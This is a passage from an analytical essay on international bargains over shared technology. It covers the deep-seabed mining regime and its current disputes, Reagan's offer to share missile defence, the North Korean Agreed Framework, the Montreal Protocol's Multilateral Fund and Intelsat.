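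Britain accepted most of the convention but wanted its mining rules changed, particularly those on technology transfer. West Germany, which imported nearly all its metals, objected to letting officials decide how much metal reached the market. The convention gave it an incentive to join by placing a new international court, the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, but West Germany had not signed when the signing period ended in December 1984.

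The developing countries replied that the technology rules did not confiscate anything, since the Enterprise would pay a commercial price, and that the reserved sites would be useless to them without equipment and finance. Production limits mattered to countries such as Zambia and Zaire, which depended heavily on exports of copper or cobalt, because the nodules contained both metals. Canada and Australia, rich countries that exported the same metals from mines on land, had also sought protection.

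Their other argument was that the convention was a package. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, insisted that states could not claim the parts they liked and ignore the rest. Developing countries had accepted passage through straits and other rules that the naval powers wanted, partly in return for Part XI. In March 1983 Reagan did roughly what Koh had warned against when he announced that the United States would treat the convention's navigation rules as existing customary law and claimed a 200-mile economic zone. The United States could thus get much of what it had been offered in exchange for restraint without agreeing to that restraint.

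### Mining laws outside the treaty

Companies began pressing for a national law long before Reagan's election. In November 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, claimed 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor and asked the State Department to protect its rights, but the department declined. *Deep Seabed Mining* (1976), a record of hearings by the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries, covers three bills to regulate mining until an international system was ready.

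In June 1980 President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It allowed the government to license American companies to explore, but permitted no commercial mining before 1988, to leave time for a treaty. It claimed no sovereignty over the seabed. A companion law taxed future production at about 0.75 per cent of the metals' value, less than a sixth of the lowest simple royalty in Part XI. The money was to go into a fund for sharing under an eventual treaty. In 1978 the Group of 77 had argued, through its chairman, Satya Nandan of Fiji, that such laws would violate the 1970 declaration.

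West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and Italy passed mining laws of their own. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a procedure for settling overlapping claims, and in August 1984 eight countries promised not to license mining in areas that another of them had already licensed. These agreements gave companies some protection against one another's claims, but not against claims by Soviet or Indian rivals.

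The UN conference had tried to keep these countries in. Its final package promised early investors, some of them American, priority over later applicants and exploration areas of up to 150,000 square kilometres. Japan thought these areas too large, and its delegate said that 60,000 or 80,000 square kilometres would be enough, according to the record of the United Nations' *178th meeting* (1982). Two days later the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela for other reasons. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign the convention, and the Soviet Union signed it that December.

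### What the 1994 Agreement changed

In 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks on the mining rules. Nandan, by then a UN official, started the process and later chaired the group that drafted the final text, so the history he co-wrote is partly an account of his own work. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on Part XI on 28 July 1994. The Agreement formally "implements" the convention but prevails over it where the two conflict.

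| | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy an equivalent | No compulsory sale; buyers use the open market or joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling; international trade rules limit subsidies |
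| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty, and $1 million a year before production | Rates to be set later, in line with those for mines on land; no annual fee before production |
| Harm to mines on land | Compensation or other help for developing countries | Help only from money left after running costs |
| Council votes | Two-thirds or three-quarters on most important questions | Two-thirds, but a majority of any one interest group can block |
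| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could rewrite the system after a review | No such review; amendments need consensus in the Council |

The voting rule gave industrial countries most of the protection they had asked for. The largest consumers of the metals have four seats on the Council, and the largest investors in seabed mining have another four. Any three countries in either group can block a decision. The Agreement also guarantees the United States a seat if it joins, by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy in 1994. The Council and Assembly must work from the recommendations of a finance committee that includes the five largest contributors when they decide on budgets and the sharing of money.

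The common heritage principle and the duty to share benefits fairly survived. An applicant still has to offer a site for the Enterprise or a developing country. But the Enterprise lost its guaranteed finance and its claim on other companies' technology, so it would have to find a partner willing to supply money and technology.

### Why the terms changed

Market ideology explains much of the refusal in 1982. Reagan's objections were partly about who should run an economy, and his predecessors had been ready to negotiate on most of the same points. But governments with different politics also wanted to keep the option of mining on their own terms. A Democratic president and Congress enacted the 1980 law. West Germany had a Social Democratic chancellor when it abstained, and France's Socialist government voted for the convention but still joined the other mining states' agreements.

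The final terms also differed somewhat from Kissinger's offer. He had spoken of technology transfer without saying that every mining contract would require it, and he had proposed a review without agreeing that other countries could impose its results. Even so, the American reversal shows how a change of government can lower q, the chance that a promise will hold. The developing countries had given up their demand for an Enterprise monopoly partly in exchange for offers that the United States withdrew two administrations later.

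By 1990 the dispute had lost much of its ideological force. The Soviet bloc was collapsing, and many developing countries were selling state companies and seeking foreign investment. Nandan and colleagues say these changes made it timely to reconsider the mining rules. An international state-owned company with rights over private technology had fewer defenders than in 1976.

Metal prices had mattered for longer. They were weak for most of the 1980s, the consortia cut their spending, and by 1994 nobody had mined nodules commercially. Developing countries that accepted the new terms were therefore giving up no existing income. But low prices also meant that the old rules cost industrial countries very little, since a production ceiling does not hurt a company that has no plans to produce. Low prices alone did not bring a settlement in the 1980s, and Washington's continued refusal suggests that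 it cared more about precedent and control than about the money.

The final push probably came in November 1993, when the convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant that it would come into force a year later. Almost all sixty ratifying states were developing countries. They would soon have an International Seabed Authority and an Enterprise without the governments that were supposed to pay for them, and they were not exercising any restraint that they could abandon in protest. The industrial countries could stay out, but their companies would then have lacked a title that the whole world recognised.

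Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997. The United States got most of what Reagan had asked for and signed the Agreement the day after its adoption, but the Senate has never approved it.

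## Has the seabed regime paid anyone or held back mining?

The International Seabed Authority has existed since November 1994 but still has no mining revenue to share, because nobody has mined the international seabed commercially. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) calls deep-sea mining "an activity never undertaken before", although companies have lifted nodules in trials since the 1970s.

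Exploration contracts, which give the holder the sole right to survey an area for one kind of mineral, are much more common. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 in force at the end of January. Nineteen are for nodules, eight for sulphides (deposits around hot springs on the ocean floor) and four for the metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains. Twenty-one companies and government bodies hold these contracts.

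Six of the nodule contracts date from 2001 and were supposed to last fifteen years. The Council extended them by five years in 2016 and again in 2021. It extended them a third time in March 2026, the International Seabed Authority reported in May. Many contractors now spend far less on exploration than they had planned, which they blame on the lack of rules for commercial mining. The Council has been drafting those rules since 2014. In July 2025 it finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*). A year later it again failed to adopt them, and it will resume work on them in March 2027.

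Seven of the nineteen nodule contracts cover reserved areas, the sites that earlier applicants had to hand over for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two of them, but the contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), are subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Kiribati's contractor lost its technical partner, another firm in The Metals Company's group, in 2025 and asked to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner. This supports the developing countries' old complaint that a reserved site is of little use without equipment and finance.

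The seabed regime has so far cost its members money. They pay the International Seabed Authority's running costs, and the benefits they have received are mainly training places that contractors must provide. By July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six of those had never paid anything.

### How much would each country get?

Negotiators have not settled what a miner would pay. A royalty takes a percentage of the value of the metal, whether or not the mine makes a profit. A profit share takes a percentage of what remains after costs. If the hypothetical consortium selling $400 million of metal a year spent $380 million producing it, the 1982 convention's opening royalty of $20 million would take the entire profit, while a 25 per cent profit share would take $5 million. If metal prices doubled and costs stayed the same, the royalty would yield $40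 million and the profit share $105 million. A royalty is easier to audit than a profit share, because a company can move profits between its subsidiaries. It also brings in money earlier, but less during a boom.

The draft rules also include an "equalization measure", meant to stop contractors that pay little or no tax at home from undercutting those that pay more. Delegates still disagree about whether later changes to the payment system should apply to existing contracts. Contractors want to know their costs in advance, while countries that agree to low rates now may want to raise them if mining proves lucrative.

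The International Seabed Authority's budget for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million, or about $15.4 million a year. Running costs would use up more than three-quarters of the $20 million royalty. If the remaining $4.6 million were split equally among 172 members, each would get about $27,000.

How much each country receives depends heavily on the formula. If members divided the same money by population instead of equally, India would get about $900,000 and Nauru, with some 12,000 people, less than $10. A third approach gives more weight to people in poorer countries. If the weight were inversely proportional to average income, a country with an average income of $2,000 would receive twenty times as much per person as one with $40,000. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of average income, the poorer country would receive about four and a half times as much per person.

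Many mines would raise more money than one, but published modelling suggests a limit. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Council about an economic study in which seabed mining could cause losses of $1.9 billion on land in a peak year. The group said this would far exceed the International Seabed Authority's revenue that year. Revenue of $1.9 billion, split equally, would give each member about $11 million, so by the group's account each would receive much less. Oceans North opposes early mining and has reason to stress the losses, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the meeting includes no more hopeful estimate.

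In 1967, Pardo suggested that an international agency might have $5 billion a year to spend on development by 1975. That is nearly $50 billion in today's money, at least 25 times the study's upper limit for a peak year. His estimate assumed narrow coastal zones, so it included offshore oil and gas that coastal states later claimed.

The same group quoted a report in which consultants found that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The consultants concluded that the International Seabed Authority could not compensate such countries and still have a surplus to share. In July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission that would assess these losses.

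Members are also discussing a "common heritage fund" that would spend the money on projects instead of paying governments directly. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, warned that applying for a grant could feel very different from receiving a share by right. Costa Rica and several other countries want to settle the method before mining starts. The Finance Committee is due to compare the two options for the Council in 2027.

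### Nauru's deadline

Under the 1994 Agreement, a member whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application, using the convention and whatever draft rules it has.

Nauru invoked this clause in June 2021 on behalf of NORI. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no rules adopted. The Council declared that nobody should mine until it had adopted them, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could lawfully reject an application on that ground. NORI did not submit an application, so the disagreement was never resolved. Industrial countries had wanted the clause to protect them from obstruction by a hostile majority, but the first government to use it was that of a small Pacific island working with a foreign company.

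Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, complained at the July 2026 meeting that there was still no deadline for adopting the rules. Its delegate said that a process that "outlasts its own purpose" benefits no one.

### The American route

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply for permission to mine under the 1980 American mining law instead. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits, including for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. TMC USA then applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), TMC USA's application covers many of the areas that its sister companies hold under international contracts.

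Others followed, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., whose paperwork passed an early check (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). Applications under American law overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, which particularly worried the African members.

NOAA later certified TMC USA's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September. They accuse the agency of withholding the studies that the public was entitled to comment on, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning,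 according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

In November, the United States awarded seabed mining leases in its own waters, off American Samoa. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Just before the auction, a judge threw out the federal fisheries agency's approval of the sale (The Northern Miner (2026), in *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*). These leases do not involve the common heritage, but the price suggests that bidders did not expect large, quick profits.

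### An inquiry and an extension

The International Seabed Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. In January 2026 its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, asked all 21 contractors about possible breaches. None reported any, but two said the request was unlawful.

NORI and TOML then took the International Seabed Authority to the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. It was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the companies.

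Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and several said the extension did not clear the company. Environmental campaigners saw it as a reward for bypassing the international system. Greenpeace pointed out that the chamber had not ordered an extension. It also argued that the American applications depend on data NORI and TOML gathered under their international contracts, and that those contracts keep competitors out of the same areas.

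China told the Council that finishing the mining rules would be the most effective response to countries acting alone. Russia called on the United States to join the convention and stop creating a parallel system. Japan also wanted the rules finished, but mainly to give contractors legal certainty after years of delay. The United States, attending as an observer, said it still supported international rules, provided they were workable and did not favour state-subsidised companies. The Council seat promised to the United States in 1994 is still available, because members agreed when they elected Italy in July that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

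### What can a country outside the convention lawfully do?

The American government argues that it is not bound by Part XI because it never accepted it. It regards the mining system as a contract among the convention's members, and deep seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas that predates the convention and still exists. In its view, American companies must respect other countries' use of the same freedom but do not need the International Seabed Authority's permission.

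Most members that spoke in July rejected this. France said any activity outside the international system would violate international law, and Carvalho had said much the same when The Metals Company announced its plan. On this view, the rule that nobody may appropriate the deep seabed has become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. Its defenders can cite the 1970 declaration, which the United States voted for, and the convention's 172 members. They can add that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and that a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it.

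The United States has a serious reply, because a country that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming may be exempt from it, and Washington has maintained since the 1970s that its companies may mine. Several other industrial countries passed their own mining laws in the 1980s, which weakens the claim that everyone had accepted the rule by then. No court has decided the matter. In July Carvalho proposed asking the tribunal's seabed chamber whether the ban on appropriation is customary law. Members could not agree on whether to ask or what to ask, and China wanted to add a question about countries outside the convention. An advisory opinion would not bind the United States.

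Some points are less disputed. The United States can license mining on its own continental shelf and regulate what its citizens do at sea. It cannot claim sovereignty over the international seabed or make other countries treat an American permit as exclusive, and it cannot sponsor a contractor before the International Seabed Authority without joining the convention.

Convention members have promised not to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system, so a ship owner, smelter or buyer in a member country could face legal trouble at home. Greenpeace has made that argument about Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company that agreed to supply TMC USA's mining equipment. How much this deters anyone will depend on whether governments enforce that promise against their own firms.

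### A different reason to wait

While the United States tried to speed up mining, other countries called for a halt. Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022. Forty-six governments, more than a quarter of the membership, supported a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" by the end of July 2026. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined at that month's meeting.

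Supporters of a moratorium point out that scientists know little about deep-sea species or how long they would take to recover, and warn that environmental damage might be irreversible. Supporters of mining answer that it would do less damage than mining on land and would supply metals for batteries and defence. Nauru argues that the convention provides no basis for a moratorium and that caution does not justify an indefinite ban.

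The campaign for a pause on seabed mining asks countries to hold back without offering them a share of anything in return, so it is not a bargain. Some of its supporters also give up little by backing it. France and Germany both favour a pause, but both had nodule exploration contracts extended in 2026, which keeps open their chance to mine later. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, called a pause a form of leadership, but governments would have to give up more if they expected large profits soon.

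### Did the regime keep order, or was there nothing to fight over?

Defenders of the seabed regime can point to three decades in which countries obtained exploration areas peacefully. China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and several European countries all applied to the same body. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, already held exploration licences under the 1980 American law, but its British subsidiary, UK Seabed Resources, also took out international contracts in 2013 and 2016. The company evidently thought an internationally recognised title was worth having as well.

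Sceptics can reply that nobody had much reason to break the rules. The 1980 law has allowed the United States to issue mining permits since 1988, but no company applied for one until 2025. If the international system had been holding back eager miners, an American company would probably have applied sooner. The economics were also difficult, and Loke, the Norwegian firm that bought UK Seabed Resources from Lockheed, went bankrupt in 2025. In the acceptance condition, C, the value of competing, was close to zero while companies expected to lose money.

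The long absence of mining does not show whether the regime held it back, because investors may also have avoided American permits for fear that other countries would not recognise them. A better test would be the case of a company that expected to profit from mining but could not get international permission. The regime would deserve more credit if the company waited than if it got a licence from another government.

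The Metals Company comes close to that test. After waiting years for the rules, it turned to the United States, the one major maritime power outside the convention. Its choice is evidence that the regime could not restrain a determined company, but it is not clear evidence. Nobody has shown that a nodule mine can make a profit, and Trump's order was partly meant to reduce American dependence on rivals for metals, so the motives were not purely commercial. The company has also fought to keep its international contracts, which suggests that it still values the title they confer.

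No convention member has licensed mining outside the system, even though the rules are years late. So far, the regime appears to have been good at allocating exploration rights, but low expected profits probably did more than the law to prevent mining. An American permit would test members' restraint more severely, especially if the company then found the ships, smelters and buyers it needs. China, which holds five exploration contracts, would have to decide whether to keep waiting for the rules while a competitor sold metal from the same ocean floor.

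## Have other offers of shared technology bought restraint?

The offers of atomic power and seabed metals had distant delivery dates, or none, and left the amounts vague. Because both offers had both weaknesses, it is hard to tell how much each weakness mattered. Four other offers of shared technology had different terms, and governments accepted three of them.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

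In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles, including from space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could strike first without much risk of retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited both sides' defences for the same reason. Reagan tried to resolve the problem by offering to give Moscow the shield too. He had already made this offer when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find it credible.

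At Reykjavik, Reagan tied the offer to disarmament. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first afternoon records that he proposed an immediate treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. By the last session there was a timetable under which each country would halve its strategic weapons by the end of 1991 and scrap its remaining ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. After that, either could deploy defences.

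The Soviet Union would therefore have waited at least ten years for a technology that did not yet exist. Reagan said he would share it if it proved feasible, and he admitted on the last day that the United States might decide it was too expensive to build. He had to leave office in January 1989, so a successor would have had to keep the promise. Neither of the American texts reproduced in the U.S. State Department's record of the final session mentions sharing. Reagan made the offer only orally, saying that the United States would make the system available if the Soviet side wanted it.

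Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories", and that sharing its most advanced technology would amount to a second American revolution. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a guide to the American and Soviet records, gives the last item as "milking machines". Gorbachev was judging the promise (q) by what Washington already allowed its companies to sell.

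Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. He made a better argument the next morning, according to the U.S. State Department's record, when he said the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest" because a defence that everyone had would threaten no one. If he was right, later presidents would have had their own reasons to keep the promise. But knowing how a shield works helps a country get through it, so the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to withhold the details.

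Gorbachev did not much want the technology either, so V in the acceptance condition was small as well as doubtful. He said the Soviet Union would not build a similar system and would respond in its own way. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat missile defences cheaply.

The talks broke down over testing. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and complained that they were about to lose an agreement over one word. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, because tests outside the laboratory could help develop a space-based system that would destroy the Soviet deterrent. In the experts' overnight talks, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the Americans that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

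Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its military. They also think he had largely accepted Reagan's position on research by 30 October. The Politburo was by then considering a proposal to allow tests in the air and at ground sites, but it still ruled out tests in space, which mattered most to both sides.

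When Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had once offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control, at a time when it could have "dictated to the whole world", Gorbachev moved on to his next question. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union accepted it in return for American cuts and inspections on both sides, without any promise of shared missile defence.

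### Reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, was much more specific. North Korea had built a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium for bombs. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), an international consortium set up to carry out the deal, lists the facilities North Korea agreed to freeze: a working 5-megawatt reactor, two unfinished ones of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

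In return, the consortium would supply two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Congressional Digest's *U.S.-North Korea Agreed Framework* (2003) explains that the by-products of such reactors are harder to use in weapons. The reactors also need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil for heating and electricity. The *Agreed Framework* promised that deliveries would begin within three months and eventually reach 500,000 tons a year.

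The two sides arranged their concessions in steps. North Korea had to freeze its plants at the start, but according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, it did not have to comply fully with IAEA safeguards until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. It would dismantle its old reactors later still. This order meant that North Korea would not have to give up everything before it received the new ones, and that the United States would not have to hand over working reactors before inspectors had settled how much plutonium North Korea already had. It also meant that any delay in building the new reactors would postpone the inspections and the dismantling.

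The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, from 1994 to the end of 2002. Inspectors stayed there to check, and some 8,000 spent fuel rods remained in storage. By most estimates, the small reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The two unfinished reactors together would have had fifty times its electrical capacity. North Korea never completed them, even after the deal collapsed, and that may have been the agreement's most valuable result.

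North Korea received the promised oil, though often late, but it never received the light-water reactors. The consortium didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest likely date for a working reactor. Arguments about money and design caused part of the delay. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. North Korea made things worse by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996 and firing a rocket over Japan in 1998.

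In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea later admitted having such a programme when the officials presented new evidence. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries in November. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants, and by the end of the month it had expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

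The United States argued that North Korea had cheated first by secretly enriching uranium. The agreement froze only plutonium facilities, but it also required North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment. Secret enrichment was therefore hard to reconcile with the deal.

North Korea's foreign ministry gave the opposite account on 25 October 2002. It said the United States had failed to deliver the reactors, had not normalised relations and had threatened the country instead of reassuring it. Earlier that year, President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". The ministry claimed a right to nuclear weapons for self-defence. North Korean officials later denied having admitted to an enrichment programme.

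Both sides had a real grievance. The reactors were years late, and North Korea's denials became hard to believe in 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The plant does not prove how far the work had gone by 2002. It is also unclear whether North Korea turned to uranium because the reactors were late or had always meant to keep a second route to a bomb. It tested its first bomb, a plutonium device, in October 2006, a few months after the consortium cancelled the reactors.

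### Paying to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Factories used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries that used little of them per person had ten extra years to comply, but China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, still did not join. They had done little to cause the damage, and their people were just beginning to get refrigerators.

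In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. A hypothetical refrigerator factory might need $600,000 of new equipment and spend an extra $50,000 a year for two years on substitute chemicals. Its incremental cost would be $700,000. If the new process also saved the factory $100,000, the grant would fall to $600,000.

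The first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, especially since both governments had made help with costs and technology a condition of joining.

The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. They later banned imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals, so a country that stayed out risked losing export markets for these goods. In the acceptance condition, the grants raised the value of restraint and the trade measures lowered C, the value of carrying on as before.

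The fund and the trade measures applied to China and India at the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. But the trade measures evidently influenced some governments without any payment. South Korea, whose large export industries had a lot to lose from the measures, joined the treaty in 1992 and did not draw on the fund. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations did not recognise it, but it followed the treaty's rules anyway.

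The London terms also gave recipients some protection against a broken promise. They stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that thought the help inadequate could notify the other members, who then had to decide what to do. Until they met, nobody could begin proceedings against it for missing its targets. Recipients shared control of the fund through an executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries, where a contested decision needed a majority of each group.

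As in the seabed talks, the United States worried about setting a precedent. President George H. W. Bush's administration at first opposed creating a new fund, partly because developing countries might then demand a much larger one for climate change. It dropped its opposition in June 1990, after negotiators agreed to state that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

Sharing technology proved harder than sharing money. Members promised to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned many of the patents. The fund could pay for licences but could not force companies to sell them. Indian manufacturers complained that foreign firms would license an important substitute only at a very high price or in return for control of the business.

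The Multilateral Fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, by its own count in *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about $425,000 a project, or some $130 million a year since 1991. The budget has grown as members have added other chemicals to those the fund covers, including some that warm the climate without harming ozone. In 2023 members agreed on a record $1 billion for three years, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. In May 2026 an expert panel estimated the fund's needs for the next three years (TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026)). Delegates began discussing the panel's figures in July, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. These budget talks let recipients see every few years whether the donors are still paying.

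The recipients mostly kept their promises. China ended nearly all its CFC production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. But there was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, and the following year other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers.

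The fund had advantages that nuclear bargains lacked. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available, and no government needed CFCs to defend itself. Donors also had a self-interested reason to keep paying, because a thicker ozone layer benefited them as well as the recipients.

### Sharing satellites but not rockets

Intelsat, which some researchers now propose as a model for AI, began in August 1964 as a joint venture to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and wanted foreign partners, partly because international telephone service needs participants in other countries. A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), represented the United States. Intelsat had eleven original member countries, according to Comsat's history of its first fifteen years.

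Members invested in proportion to the traffic they expected to send by satellite, and their votes were weighted by investment. Comsat, the American member, started with 61 per cent of the votes, and the European members together had 30 per cent. Other countries therefore gained a share of the business but could not outvote the Americans. Comsat also managed the system.

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement, and could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. The satellites that Intelsat began launching in 1968 could each carry 1,200 circuits. By the early 1970s, Intelsat had 77 members.

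Contracts to build the satellites spread more slowly to other countries. According to the CIA's intelligence memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States received none of this work for the first generation, 3 per cent for the second, 6 per cent for the third and between 28 and 37 per cent for the fourth. The CIA thought that European efforts to build satellites independently were partly meant to win more of the work, and saw some evidence that they had succeeded.

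In return for access, the United States wanted Intelsat's members not to build competing systems. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, and a regional rival subsidised by governments could take away its traffic. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson directed American agencies not to help other countries develop communications satellites except for use within Intelsat. Washington also had a military reason to be careful with rockets, because one that can launch a satellite can also help a country build a missile, and France was building nuclear missiles.

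France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two satellites of their own, called Symphonie. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and Europe still had no rocket that could launch them. NASA had offered in October 1968 to launch them for a fee, provided that they were experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch any later commercial version.

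From 1969 Washington tried a larger bargain, inviting Europe to join the Space Shuttle and other new projects and contribute at least 10 per cent of the shuttle's expected cost. That came to about $1 billion over ten years, roughly the cost of a European launcher. In his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, sent to Comsat's president in January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson wrote that it would suit the United States, Comsat and Intelsat if Europe paid for its share by giving up its own rocket programme. Europe would need a dependable supply of American launches in exchange.

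The terms of that supply soon worsened. In October 1970 Johnson had told the Europeans that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it, which the Europeans understood to require two-thirds of the members. If all 77 members voted, opponents would have needed 52 votes, so Europe could have protected its satellite with 26. After Comsat objected, Johnson adopted a stricter reading of Intelsat's draft rules, under which Europe would need 52 votes in favour. He admitted there was "only the remotest possibility" of getting them if the United States was opposed. The United States was losing its formal veto in Intelsat, but the launch rule would have given it much the same power.

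In September 1971 Washington stopped making launches depend on European participation in the shuttle, but it kept the two-thirds requirement. The offer, reproduced by The Black Vault, promised assistance for systems that Intelsat had endorsed. Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed that November, and its backers cancelled it in 1973. American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

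By then Europe had decided to build another rocket, with ministers from ten countries approving what became Ariane on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's account, attributes the decision to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause", but this is too simple. The final Symphonie contract dates from June 1974, almost a year after the ministers met, so only the changing American conditions of the preceding years could have influenced them. France had also wanted an independent launcher since well before Symphonie. But Britain and others had argued that buying American launches would be cheaper, and the American conditions made that argument harder to defend.

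Ariane first flew in 1979. Intelsat was an early customer, and its 1977 order had helped make the case for a company to sell the rocket commercially, the company's founder recalled in Via Satellite. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market. The United States had persuaded many countries to share a satellite network, but its attempt to keep Europe dependent on American rockets helped create a strong competitor.

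### What the four cases have in common

| | Missile defence, 1986 | Agreed Framework, 1994 | Multilateral Fund, 1990 | Intelsat, 1964 |
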